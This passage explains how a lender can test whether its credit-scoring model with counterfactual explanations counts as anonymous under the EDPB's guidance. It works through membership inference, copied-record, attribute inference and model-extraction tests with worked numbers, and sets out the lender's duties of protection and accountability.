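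Data protection law applies to the model unless it is anonymous. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or not. The assessment covers all means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. A lender can still use a model that fails this test, but it needs a legal basis and must respect borrowers' rights over their data.

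| Threat | Test | What a successful attack would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Attack the score alone, then the score with the counterfactual, using past borrowers inside and outside the training data | Evidence against anonymity, if the attacker's means are realistic |
| Copied training records | Compare counterfactuals with training records and with held-out records | Possible disclosure of borrowers' data, even without an attacker |
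| Attribute inference | Hide one feature and compare the attacker's success on members and non-members | Extra success on members is evidence against anonymity |
| Reconstruction of an applicant's record | Guess applicants' features with and without their letters | A problem of security and data minimisation, even if the model is anonymous |
| Model extraction | Measure a copy's fidelity at each number of queries, with and without counterfactuals | Mainly a commercial loss, but the lender should repeat the other tests on the copy |

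Suppose the lender tests a membership inference attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and sets the threshold so the attack wrongly flags 10 non-members. The attack finds 200 members with the score alone and 240 with the counterfactual. The TPR rises from 2% to 2.4% at an FPR of 0.1%. If one candidate in ten is a member, precision rises from 69% to 73%.

The lender could remove the marginal leakage of 0.4 percentage points by changing its counterfactuals, but the EDPB's test covers everything that an attacker can learn. If the lender's score alone identifies 2% of members this reliably, removing the counterfactual can't establish anonymity. The lender can't rely on the other 98% either, because the likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the training data. The harm from a correct identification is a separate matter. The ICO points out that membership reveals little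 if the training data covers the general population. Having once had an ordinary loan is hardly a secret, but having had one from a lender that specialises in people close to bankruptcy might be.

The test for copied records needs a baseline too, because with only three features, a counterfactual will sometimes match a real borrower by chance. Suppose 3% of counterfactuals exactly match a training record and 1% match a record in a held-out set of the same size. The difference of two percentage points suggests the generator is copying training records. The lender would then have to check whether any of the matched records are rare enough for someone to recognise the borrower.

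The extraction test can start by calculating what a counterfactual reveals about the lender's logistic model. A default probability of 0.62 corresponds to log-odds of 0.49, and approval requires log-odds of zero. If the counterfactual advises $490 less debt, that reduction must lower the log-odds by 0.49, so the weight on each $1,000 of debt must be 0.49 ÷ 0.49 = 1. The attacker can then calculate the other two weights from the scores of two different applications, one query fewer than with scores alone. Rounding the advice to $500 would hardly help, since the attacker would estimate the weight as 0.98.

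Once attackers know the weights, they can use an applicant's letter to work out private details. The score in the letter satisfies

3 × missed payments + debt − income = 0.49

with debt and income in thousands of dollars. A colleague who knows that the applicant earns $30,000 and has never missed a payment can calculate a debt of $30,490. The score alone, rounded to two decimal places, gives the debt to within about $20, so the counterfactual adds almost nothing. If the letter contained only the counterfactual, it would reveal the debt by itself. The lender therefore has to test the combination that it actually sends.

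This calculation would still be possible if the model were anonymous. The EDPB says data protection law applies to personal data that a lender collects while using a model, even an anonymous one, so the lender must protect the letters whatever the results of its membership tests.

If every attack fails, the EDPB counts this as evidence of resistance only to the attacks the lender tried. It also expects records of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from those records that the lender took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can find that the lender has failed its duty of accountability, even if nobody has shown that an attack works.
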